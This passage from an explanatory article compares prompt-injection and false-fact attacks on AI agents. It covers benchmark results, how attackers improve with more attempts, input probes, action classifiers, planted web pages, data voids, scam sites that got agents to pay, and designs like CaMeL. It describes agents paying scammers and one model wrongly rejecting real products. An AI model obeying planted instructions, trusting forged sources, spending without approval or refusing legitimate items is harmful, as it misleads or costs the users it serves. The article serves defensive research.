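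In the browser test, most of Fable 5.1's failures came through a substitute model, but that may not explain its whole deficit against Sonnet 5. Of the 29 successful attacks, 20 came through Opus 4.8, which took over in 11% of the 1,100 attempts, and one came through Opus 5, which takes over when the biology filter reacts. Fable 5.1 handled roughly 920 attempts alone, of which eight succeeded (0.9%), compared with about three in 1,100 for Sonnet 5. These counts are too small to establish a difference, especially since several successes can come from one scenario.

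A filter meant to stop users from misusing a model can therefore send a hijacked task to a model that is easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. With its newer model, Fable 5.2, requests that the hacking filter flags still go to Opus 4.8 in most Claude applications, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The cleanest test would be to run identical attacks on Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 with the substitution turned off. Outside testers can't do this because Anthropic now requires them to keep these filters on.

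### The attackers improve too

The success rate of attacks on the substitute model, Opus 4.8, was 0.06% for the benchmark attacks it received in place of Fable 5.1, 9.77% for the older coding attacks and almost 90% for the newer ones. Because the model stayed the same, the differences mostly reflect how good the attacks were and how well they suited the tasks.

A low attack success rate can rise sharply when the attacker improves. In the same 40 coding scenarios, the rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan trained its attacking program for longer and on more varied attacks. The rate against Sonnet 5 rose from 0.3% to 19.47%. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker much more powerful than most real ones, since it practises on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers seldom know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts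 make them more likely to be caught.

The Gray Swan benchmark also became harder during 2026. In July, The Decoder reported rates at 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. The September card lists 4.8% and 6.5% for the same models, by which time the results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the testers had turned on the substitutions. Comparing Fable 5.1's September score of 1.0% with Opus 5's July score of 2.0% would therefore badly underestimate the improvement.

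Anthropic's models may have another advantage on such benchmarks. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models to help make those models more robust. If developers train on those attacks, later models will do better on similar ones but may not resist new kinds. But Anthropic points out that models which took part in a competition tend to look worse on the resulting benchmark, because people designed the attacks for them. It therefore reports only models that didn't take part.

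Attacks written for one model often work on others. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models. But they also found 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen and on none of the closed commercial models. A new model can thus be harder to attack because it is unfamiliar, and this advantage may fade once attackers have practised on it. Successful attacks accumulated at about the same rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

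An agent's vulnerability also depends on the kind of task. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding test. When the agent worked through a screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts. By September the pattern was reversed for Fable 5.1, which resisted attacks very well in computer use and did worst in coding.

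Repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each attempt had the same independent chance. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded at least once 33.6% of the time, and 100 attempts did so 63% of the time. With an independent 4.7% chance per attempt, ten would succeed at least once about 38% of the time and 100 over 99%. Some scenarios must be much more resistant than others, so an attacker who can choose among victims has a better chance than the average.

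### Filters on what comes in

Developers can also put checks around an agent. One kind examines what the agent reads, before the agent acts on it.

General-purpose filters have done poorly at stopping hidden instructions. In a part of *INFUSE* where attacks often worked, about 44% still succeeded against existing chatbot safety filters. A planted instruction to copy a file may contain nothing that such a filter would flag as harmful. Adding defensive instructions to the agent's prompt worked better, cutting the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. It also affected some models' performance on ordinary tasks.

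Anthropic uses prompt injection probes, which check the agent's tool results for anything that looks like a planted instruction. The table shows their effect against the stronger coding attacker, again with reasoning on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
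| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes moved Fable 5.1 from second place to first. They cut the attack success rate by 80% for Opus 5 but only 19% for Sonnet 5, perhaps because the attacks that fool Sonnet 5 are subtle ones that the probes also miss. Whatever the reason, a company can't estimate the combined rate by multiplying a model's own attack success rate by the share of attacks that a filter lets through, because the two depend on each other.

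The probes stopped most attempts, but an attacker who tried 200 times still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario (last column).

In computer use, the probes made no difference to Fable 5.1, which had let through two of 2,800 attacks with or without them.

### Checks on what goes out

The other kind of check examines what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The classifier doesn't need to recognise the planted text, because an action such as sending private keys to an unknown address looks dangerous whatever led to it.

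In the browser test, auto mode reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to zero. One attack on Fable 5 succeeded, after Opus 4.8 had taken over. Differences of several percentage points between the models almost disappeared.

Zero successes in 1,100 attempts would normally suggest a true success rate below about 0.3%, but only for attacks like those tested. The test used attacks written for Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to get past auto mode. Dziemian and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt can easily defeat defences once reported to have a 0% attack success rate.

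Two good layers of defense can make successful attacks rare, but a determined attacker might still get through. With probes, 18.21% of the stronger coding attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. If an action check caught 89% of those, as it did with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's earlier study, about 2% of attempts would still succeed. An attacker with 200 independent attempts would then almost certainly succeed at least once. This estimate is rough because it combines separate tests, and real attempts aren't independent.

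Action checks are also weaker when the harmful action looks like ordinary work. Gray Swan deliberately used such actions in its competition. An email assistant marks emails as read all day, and doing so is harmful only when the user needed to see the message. A check would have to allow this action to keep the assistant useful, and would then miss the attack. Anthropic says all the successful attacks in its browser test were in low-severity scenarios, which may be partly because small harms are harder to distinguish from normal behaviour.

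### A lower success rate and a larger prize

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder recounts. Its later tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that the difficulty lies in material from outside the chat. Attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An agent can be suspicious of strange requests in a chat, but it has to take outside material seriously to be useful.

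Which company has made the most progress is hard to say. In Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0% at 15 attempts. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic doesn't know which safeguards the other developers had switched on. The developers' own publications don't help much because they all reported different tests, as VentureBeat found in June 2026.

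Within the Claude family, though, the improvement is large, and it came as the models became more capable. Suppose training and safeguards reduce an attack's chance of success from 5% to 0.1%, while the value of a successful attack stays the same. By the forger's formula, the attacker's expected gain from each email falls by a factor of 50.

Attackers will probably gain more from hijacking an agent as agents take on more work. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work for days and direct hundreds of other agents, and users who delegate that much work will usually have to give it access to more files, accounts and permissions. If a hijacked agent has access to everything on a company's network instead of a single inbox, the attacker's gain could easily grow by more than a factor of 50.

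## Web pages that give AI agents false facts

A dishonest seller can profit from shopping agents by publishing invented test results for them to find. The page doesn't need commands that hijack the agent, because using claims from web pages is part of the agent's job. Stronger models seem to reject planted claims more often, but they may also find more of them, and the main experiments don't measure the two effects together.

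### Why training against hidden instructions doesn't help

Training a model to put the user's request above instructions planted in a web page helps when the two conflict, but a false fact may not conflict with the request. A shopper who asks which air purifier cleans best wants the agent to use test results, so the agent is still following the request when it repeats a false test result from the page. A filter that searches the page for commands will also miss the false result, because it isn't a command.

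In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared commands with claims as ways to manipulate search agents. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the top search results with pages promoting a product or service. An attack succeeded if the model recommended that product or service in its answer. The table gives the averages across all models.

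| Planted material | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Hidden command to the agent | 0.3% |
| Hidden false claim | 2.4% |
| False claim in the search-result summary only | 1.2% |
| One page that looks official | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| An official-looking page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

The first two attacks used the same parts of a page, which software reads but people don't see. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden command worked in 2.3% of cases and the hidden claim in 18.2%.

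*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models by adding one unreliable page to real search results. With search tools, OpenAI's GPT-5 never followed a planted instruction, but other kinds of unreliable page still misled it. Across the models, false information was the most serious of the five risks tested.

### What makes a model accept a claim

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, such as a date of birth. Each table came with an invented source. The models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

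Repetition easily overturned this preference, though. When a social media account's table appeared twice and a government agency's table once, all 13 models favoured the account. The repetition shifted the probability of the answer by about 30 percentage points on average. Attributing the second copy to a different account raised the shift only to 34 points. Putting both accounts' names above a single table produced a shift of just 6 points, and the models still favoured the agency. The models responded mostly to the repeated text and much less to the number of accounts behind it.

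Chen and colleagues got a different result with Gemini 3 Flash. Extra copies of one official-looking page made little difference, but attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one supporting page, 55% with two different ones and 77% with three. The results may differ because Schuster's models were older and had to choose an answer without reasoning first. In both studies, a forger could gain by publishing more pages. A model can reasonably trust three independent reviews more than one, but the forger's pages only appear to be independent.

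Telling a model to be careful helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues added a warning about unreliable sources and planted text, which cut successful attacks on Gemini 3 Flash from 31.4% to 24.6% and on MiniMax-M2.7 from 17.4% to 6.1%. Schuster and colleagues found that a similar instruction usually wasn't enough to restore the original ranking of sources. They had more success training a small model to give the same answer with and without repetition. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, although they tested it only on the same kind of table.

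A model can also identify a source as unreliable and still use it, as some models did with the fabricated prescription. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini could identify many unreliable pages when that was its only task, but often relied on such pages when answering a question. Using GPT-4.1-mini as a separate filter roughly halved the attack success rate, while a reminder in the agent's prompt had little effect.

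### Planted pages on the live web

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described planting an article on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It took him 20 minutes to write. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude was the only leading chatbot that resisted it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). But Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this topic, so his page had little competition.

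A data void is a topic about which little or no reliable material exists online. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids by inventing harmless falsehoods, such as that all small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. They published one web page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

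The planted material appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. The type of website mattered most. Pages on an established site appeared in 56% of answers. Pages on new sites appeared in 29% when the researchers had submitted the sites to Google, and in none when they had left search engines to find them.

The 31% includes answers that cited a page in order to doubt it. But only 27% of the answers that used or cited the fabricated material included a warning or expressed any doubt, so about one answer in five overall passed it on without comment. Answers to sceptical questions included warnings more often than answers to neutral ones (41% against 16%), but scepticism had no clear effect on whether answers used or cited the material.

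Unreliable pages can mislead agents even when nobody planted them for an experiment. Dong and colleagues asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Search changed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting risky or unproven treatments. They also describe a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page.

### Sites built to take an agent's money

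In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, described two sets of websites aimed at AI agents. In one set, a site posed as software documentation and claimed that fixing an error required a $3 licence. In the other, a site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it with 26 models in a test environment. Four models paid for the licence: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model accepted the fake DeBank site when the real one was available for comparison. When the real site was unavailable, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another.

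Both sites also contained hidden instructions, so these tests can't separate the effect of the false claim from that of the command. Zscaler didn't show that any real agent had paid. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, possibly from earlier scams. The test agent had no spending limit. Many owners would want to approve payments themselves, but a developer might well approve $3 for a licence that the documentation appears to require.

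### Do propaganda sites sway chatbots?

The best-known field evidence comes from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, apparently to influence chatbots more than people. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites an estimate that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

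In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less repetition. They put 13 questions to four chatbots several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers that cited one were responses to narrow questions rather than to questions about broad claims that the news media had widely debunked. The researchers conclude that chatbots use these sites when they can find little else on the subject.

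Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own study was small, and they collected every answer on one day in April 2025.

The two sides disagree less about the cause than their headlines suggest. Ridl, a website about Russian affairs, argues that their findings are compatible because a lack of other sources explains which questions are vulnerable, but somebody still has to supply the falsehood. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. NewsGuard's later report, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24%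 in English. It similarly attributes the gap to the sources available in each language.

They still disagree about the size of the problem and about whether millions of articles achieve more than a few pages would. Germain needed one page, and Guerra's team needed one per topic. A huge network may mainly increase the chance that a page already exists for any obscure question someone asks. It might also influence models through their training data, which is why TildeOpen's developers filtered out the network's sites. But filtering training data doesn't stop a chatbot from finding the sites in a live search, and blocking them there may not be enough. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the sites directly but then began citing the network's social media posts.

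NewsGuard's broader audits of false news claims show one way a more helpful chatbot can spread more falsehoods. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the overall increase may have come from answering questions that chatbots would previously have refused.

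Later tests had more encouraging results, though they used different questions. NewsGuard's January 2026 audit put the rate at just over 28%. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, but advised more caution with some AI summaries above search results.

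### Three sellers and one invented test

Suppose three sellers each offer an air purifier. In independent tests, the first seller's purifier removes 90% of particles, the second's 85% and the third's 70%. The third seller's website lists a result of 99% from a laboratory that doesn't exist.

An agent that compares only prices and star ratings will never see this figure. A more capable agent searches further, opens the laboratory report and reads the right number from a long table. These abilities help the forger. The agent may then look up the laboratory, notice that only the seller mentions it and find the independent result of 70%, all of which helps the shopper. If the purifier came out last week, though, there is no independent result to find. The seller could also build a website for the laboratory. (Even a signed report from a real laboratory could be wrong.)

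In the forger's formula, finding and understanding the page raises r, while checking it raises d. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that an agent recommends the third purifier whenever it accepts the false result.

| Agent | Finds and understands the page | Rejects the result | Recommends the forger's purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30% | 20% | 24% |
| Stronger, independent test exists | 90% | 85% | 13.5% |
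| Stronger, no independent test | 90% | 40% | 54% |

Compared with the weaker agent, the stronger agent is safer for the established purifier but more than twice as likely to recommend the new purifier. To be as safe as the weaker agent, it would have to reject about 73% of the false results it read.

### Are stronger models safer?

Among models from the same company, the more expensive ones usually resist planted claims better. The table shows the share of all attacks that succeeded in Chen and colleagues' tests.

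| Company | Cheaper model | Attacks that succeeded | More expensive model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | 20.1% | V4-Pro | 9.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% |

Differences between companies' models can be larger, however. Attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded about three times as often as attacks on GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model.

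Dong and colleagues also found that models which reason before answering were generally harder to mislead, and that further searching helped. About 74% of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded when it could decide how much to search, compared with 37% when it had to search nine times. But the researchers planted the bad page only in the first search, so every later search returned only genuine results. An attacker with several pages could plant false results in later searches too. The test may also make strong models look harder to mislead than they are, because the researchers kept only cases that had fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. Cases that had fooled the stronger GPT-5-mini were more effective overall.

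A model that resists false web pages in one task may not resist them in another. Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend add-ons for AI agents, and planted three pages supporting the same fabricated add-on. GPT-5.4-mini, which had resisted almost every other attack, recommended the fake in 17 of 18 cases, and the more capable GPT-5.5 did so in 16. The researchers suspect that GPT models search little and rely on what they learned in training. That would protect them on questions about familiar products but not about new software.

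Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the fakes, but it was also too suspicious. In eight of ten cases without any attack, it denied that the real AI assistant OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. A model that rejects everything unfamiliar will have a low attack success rate but be little help to someone buying a new product.

None of these comparisons shows whether a stronger model is more likely to find a false page in the first place. Chen's and Dong's teams put the page directly into the search results, so they measured only whether a model rejects a planted claim. Guerra and colleagues let the models find the pages themselves and saw no large difference between them, but the three models came from different companies and didn't form a ranking from weak to strong. So stronger models are probably safer when good independent sources exist, but for data voids it is uncertain whether they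 are safer or more vulnerable.

Researchers could test this in an artificial shop like the one in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), which randomises prices, ratings, reviews and badges to see how each affects an agent's choice. They could add a seller with invented test results, provide independent tests for half the products, and let weaker and stronger models from the same company search for themselves. For each model, they would record how often it found the false results, how often it accepted them and how often it bought the product.

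## What proof of origin can and cannot establish

Proof of origin can establish who issued an input and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the content is true or safe to act on. The BBC journalist who ranked himself first at eating hot dogs published the claim on his own website. A digital signature on the page would have confirmed that it came from him, but the claim would still have been false. Proof of origin still rules out many forgeries, because a forger must steal a key, deceive or bribe someone who holds one, or insert the false content before that person signs.

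### How a digital signature works

A signer has two linked keys, both long numbers: a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. To sign a receipt, a restaurant's software computes a hash, a short string that changes completely if even one character of the receipt changes. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which goes to the customer with the receipt.

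The company that pays the claim computes the hash of the receipt and uses the restaurant's public key to check the signature against it. If the employee has changed $48 to $480, the hash is different and the check fails. The employee could sign the altered receipt with another key, but that signature won't match the restaurant's public key. The company therefore has to know which public key belongs to the restaurant. It usually learns this from a certificate, a statement that links a key to its holder and is signed by somebody the company already trusts.

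Content with a valid signature can still be deceptive. A dishonest waiter can sign a receipt for a dinner that never took place, and a driver can take a signed photograph of a staged accident. A colleague's signed email can contain an instruction that hijacks the recipient's AI agent, and the colleague may have unknowingly copied that instruction from a web page.

### A genuine passport with a blended photograph

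*Basics of ePassport Cryptography*, from the United Nations civil aviation agency (ICAO), explains the chain of signatures used in passport chips. Each country has a top-level key that signs certificates for its document signers, and a document signer's key signs the data on each chip. A border gate checks the chip's signature, then the document signer's certificate. If someone has swapped the photograph on a stolen passport's chip, the signature check fails.

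A forger could instead copy a whole chip, including its valid signature. ICAO lists optional mechanisms against such clones. In one, the gate sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key that the forger can't read out.

Proof of origin doesn't help if the passport office accepts a morph. The office signs the chip with the blended photograph on it, and the signature then correctly confirms that the country issued this passport with this photograph. Ngan and Grother use the term "fraudulently obtained genuine" for such documents. The valid signature may even help the forger, since an officer who sees that the chip has passed has less reason to look closely.

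To keep morphs out, the agency has to control how the photograph is taken. In the safest arrangement Ngan and Grother describe, the applicant sits for the photograph in front of a trusted member of staff. To save people long journeys, an agency can authorise trained photographers at post offices or town halls, who send the pictures to it directly. Unstaffed photo booths can also work if the hardware prevents anyone from uploading or altering a picture.

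Ngan and Grother trust unattended capture less. Someone could hold a tablet showing a morph up to the booth's camera, and the booth would faithfully transmit a picture of the morph. So a booth needs a liveness check as well as secure hardware.

Supervised capture has limits too. An applicant with somebody else's birth certificate could still get a passport with a genuine photograph and a false name. Supervised capture also protects only new passports, so a morph in a ten-year passport issued the day before a country changes its rules can work for another decade. It may still be more durable than morph detection, and Biometric Update reports that trusted capture should be part of the long-run solution.

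### Checking the phone as well as the face

A bank that verifies customers remotely can't supervise the camera, but it can ask for evidence about the phone. In device attestation, a secure chip in the phone signs a statement about the device, for example that nobody has modified the operating system and that the bank's app is running. The bank includes a random number in its request so that an attacker can't reuse an old statement. A laptop program that imitates a phone and sends a prepared video should fail, because it has no key certified by the manufacturer to sign the statement with.

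The app can also look for signs that a video didn't come from the camera. It might detect a virtual camera, a program that supplies video as if it were a camera. It might also flash a colour on the screen and check whether the face reflects it, but this test will get weaker if generators become able to add the right reflection in real time. Attestation doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how the video looks.

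Attestation can show that a phone is genuine and unmodified, but not that its camera is filming a real person. Such a phone can film a synthetic face on another screen, so the bank still needs a liveness check. Ngan and Grother therefore want secure photo apps to defend against both injected video and copies shown to the camera, and they still rank such apps below supervised capture. Some honest customers also have old or modified phones that fail attestation. If the bank offers them an easier check, attackers will use it too.

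### Signed scans and matched receipts

DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, can store digital signatures. A scanner can sign an image when it creates it, and a technician or doctor can add another signature when they approve it. If an intruder then adds a tumour to the image, the scanner's signature no longer matches it. But the software that displays the scan has to check for a valid signature and treat a missing one as a warning, because otherwise the intruder can delete the signature.

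It isn't clear how many hospitals use these signatures, but those that weren't even encrypting their scans when Mirsky's team ran its tests in 2019 probably weren't checking signatures either.

A scanner's digital signature would make it harder to submit a wholly synthetic X-ray, but a patient could still submit a signed X-ray of somebody else's arm. An insurer would need the hospital to confirm who was scanned, and the hospital could be wrong if that person had used someone else's name.

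A company can often avoid relying on receipts for expense claims. If the employee paid with a company card, the card network supplies a record of the merchant, date and amount that the employee can't edit. A receipt for a dinner that never happened will have no matching payment.

Matching also makes forgery detection cheaper. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, ten of them $100 forgeries, the best practical detector wrongly flagged about 700 honest claims, and reviews cost roughly $2,800. If 90% of the honest claims match a card payment and none of the forgeries do, the company has to run the detector on only about 1,000 claims, and it wrongly flags about 70. Reviews then cost around $320, and the company still saves just under $1,000 on forged claims.

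A card record usually shows only a total, so it can't show whether a $48 restaurant bill was a business dinner or a birthday present. If a company also reimburses cash payments, forgers can avoid the check against card records by claiming they paid in cash.

Structured electronic invoices go further by sending the amounts from the supplier's software as labelled data, so the buyer's software doesn't have to read a photograph. In some countries, including Italy, invoices pass through a government platform. A customer can't alter an invoice that goes straight from the supplier to the company. A dishonest supplier can still bill for goods that never arrived, so the company also needs to match invoices to orders and deliveries.

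### Content Credentials and the Nikon camera

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops a standard for signing photographs, video and other media. Its Content Credentials can record who created an image, what edits were made and with which tools. According to *Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026), the coalition aims to cover an image's whole path, from capture through processing and delivery to verification.

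Few images online carry these credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on a monitoring project by the International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets metadata standards for news. In mid-2026 the project found credentials in 15 of the 6,845 images it had analysed, or 0.22%. A news editor who rejected every picture without credentials would discard about 998 in 1,000, nearly all presumably without good reason.

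Many pictures lose their credentials before they reach the reader. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), a sympathetic blog post about the standard, says that social media platforms and professional publishing software routinely strip metadata. Its author struggled to find even one photograph that had kept its credentials through commercial cameras and software. That photograph had them only in its larger version, not in the smaller copy on the page.

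Platforms also overlook labels that do survive. IPTC describes a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator in which Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's image generator as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. Meta had labelled the pictures in an ordinary metadata field, which the other platforms apparently didn't check. Such fields are also easy to fake. False labels of this kind led medical models to reject genuine scans. A signature would at least show who had attached the label.

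The best-known failure involved a camera with a valid key. In September 2025, Adam Horshack found that the multiple-exposure mode on his Nikon Z6 III could combine signed and unsigned pictures into one authenticated file (PetaPixel, *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*, 2025). He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025). The mathematics of the signature worked as intended, but the camera had signed a picture that its sensor did not capture.

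Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new users from installing certificates but left existing ones in place. It then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. This also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. Revocation works only if the software that checks a picture also checks that the certificate is still valid. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images.

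The lock in a browser is a widely used proof of origin for web pages. It shows that the connection leads to the site named in the address bar. The secure connection can stop someone from tampering with a newspaper's page in transit, but a scammer can get a certificate for their own address. An AI agent that checks only for a valid certificate will therefore trust a fake site as readily as the real one.

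### Agents that take commands only from the user

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks the origin of text inside an AI agent. It doesn't need signatures, because the software around the models already records which text the user typed and which came from a tool. The design builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split the work between a language model that plans and another that reads.

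*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that reads the messages, extracts Bob's address and emails him the meeting time. A second model reads the messages and returns the address, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the address where the planning model can't see it.

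If a message in the channel tells the agent to forward the user's inbox, CaMeL's planner never reads it, and the program has no step that forwards anything. Unlike filters around agents, which try to detect such commands, CaMeL keeps them from the planner without having to detect them.

Someone could still post a false address for Bob, and the program would send the meeting time there. To guard against this, CaMeL's interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this record against a security policy before using a tool. A policy that allows messages only to addresses from trusted sources would block a message to the false address, but it would also block one to the correct address if Bob had posted it.

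### How much work the agent still completes

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) points out that a defence which refuses every action is perfectly secure. Security figures therefore mean little without the share of tasks completed.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested groups of cooperating agents built on five models. They gave each agent CaMeL's separation of planning from reading but no security policies. In MultiAgentDojo, which extends the AgentDojo tests to groups of agents, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

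Most of the drop in successful attacks came from two older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The separation could still be useful for GPT-5.5, since stronger attacks might succeed, as they did in Anthropic's coding tests. Making a hidden command more persuasive doesn't help the attacker if the command never reaches the planner.

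Estimates of how many tasks an agent can complete under CaMeL vary widely, even on the original AgentDojo tests. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the rival system that paper proposes. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, had to add a description of each tool's output, because CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it sees any output.

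Turning on the security policies reduces performance more. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models. With policies, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only half as many tasks. The modest loss of performance in Peters-Gill's tests therefore applies to the weaker form of protection, which stops commands but not false data.

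Such comparisons can also be unfair to the defence. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that real agents often ask a person to approve each consequential action, while benchmarks usually let an undefended agent act without asking. When they counted approvals, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing any. Their own agent, Prudentia, which tracks where data came from and plans around the security policies, completed 59.1%. People might also read approval requests more carefully if they received fewer of them. But tracking where data came from protects only against attackers, and Kolluri and colleagues caution that a person may still need to catch the model's own mistakes.

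The separation is hardest to use when an agent works through a screen, because the planner has to prepare for pop-ups and error messages it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write many alternative branches in advance. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although some small open models did better than before.

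### Why a forged fact still gets through

Suppose a shopper asks an agent built on CaMeL to buy whichever of three air purifiers has the best test result. The planner writes a program that collects the three results, picks the highest and orders that purifier. A hidden command on the third seller's page to send the shopper's card details elsewhere would have no effect, but if the page gives an invented result of 99%, the program will follow its plan and buy the third purifier.

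Dongol's formal model of agents, with computer-checked proofs, captures the same limit. When the planner never sees untrusted text, an injection can only corrupt an answer. In the forger's formula, this separation sharply reduces V, because the seller gains the profit on one purifier instead of access to everything the agent can do. It leaves r high, because the agent still has to read the page correctly. A false answer can still be expensive if the program uses it to decide where to send a large payment.

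In one AgentDojo test, a user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. Garby and colleagues think no defence that only tracks where data came from can handle such cases. They point out that four independently built systems failed on much the same cases. A policy can block payments based on untrusted files, but then the agent can't pay genuine bills that arrive in the same way.

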